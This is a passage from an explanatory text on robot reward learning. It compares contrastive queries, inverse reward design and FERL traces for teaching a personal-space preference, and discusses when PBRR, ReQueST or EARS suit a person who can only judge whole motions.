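The same labelled pairs could go into a contrastive query, with the preferred trajectory in place of the demonstration. A language model might then identify the waiting vehicles as a missing feature, and the engineer could replace part of the unreadable correction with this readable one. None of these papers tests this combination, but it would need no further labels. Inverse reward design does not suit this case, because the reward fails in the scenes it was written for. It takes little effort as a precaution when a reward still works but is about to be used in new conditions.

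**A preference that is hard to put into words.** Suppose someone wants a robot arm to leave more room in front of their face than beside their shoulder as it passes, but can't say how much. A language model would probably propose "distance from the person", which is close but treats all directions alike. With FERL, the person can show the difference by starting traces near the body on several sides and stopping each one where the arm no longer bothers them. The FERL experiments included this personal-space feature. The engineer can then plot the learned values around the body and check whether the shape looks right, which partly makes up for the network being hard to interpret.

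Traces work only if the person knows which way to move the arm. Someone who finds the robot's manner unsettling, but can't tell whether the cause is its speed, its path or its pauses, doesn't know this. They can still say which of two motions is better, so methods that learn from judgements of whole motions are more suitable. PBRR fits if a written reward and some reference behaviour already exist. ReQueST fits if they don't, though it needs a label for each step, which is awkward when the person is reacting to the motion as a whole. EARS would be a poor choice because its questions are about named quantities, and here nobody can name the quantity responsible.
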